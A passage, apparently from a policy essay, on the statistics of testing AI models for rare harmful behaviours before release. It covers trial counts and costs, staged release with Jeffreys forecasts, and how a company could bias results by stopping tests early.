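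Stricter standards soon become impossible to meet by testing alone. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no successes. At $85 a trial, that would cost about $2.5 million for one behaviour in one model version. Under the EU chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most risks, and a new version might be ready soon after. A regulator who insisted on such a bound would either block every model or push companies towards easier tests that they could repeat thousands of times.

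These objections are strong if the rule allows only release or refusal, but weaker if the company can also limit how widely it releases the model, which the EU chapter lists as a possible safety measure. After 1 incident in 50 trials, the Jeffreys forecast still meets the standard for just under 60 further risky requests. The company could allow trusted users to make that many, count the incidents and then make a new forecast. This works only for harms that the company can detect and can tolerate a few times.

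The company would have to fix its testing plan in advance, or it could keep testing until the model passed. A model with a 5% rate has an 8% chance of passing the 50-trial test. If the company may also stop after 40 clean trials, which are just enough to pass, the chance rises to at least 13%. The company could guard against this by writing down a forecast before each stage of the release, which would also start the record of forecasts and outcomes needed to test coverage.
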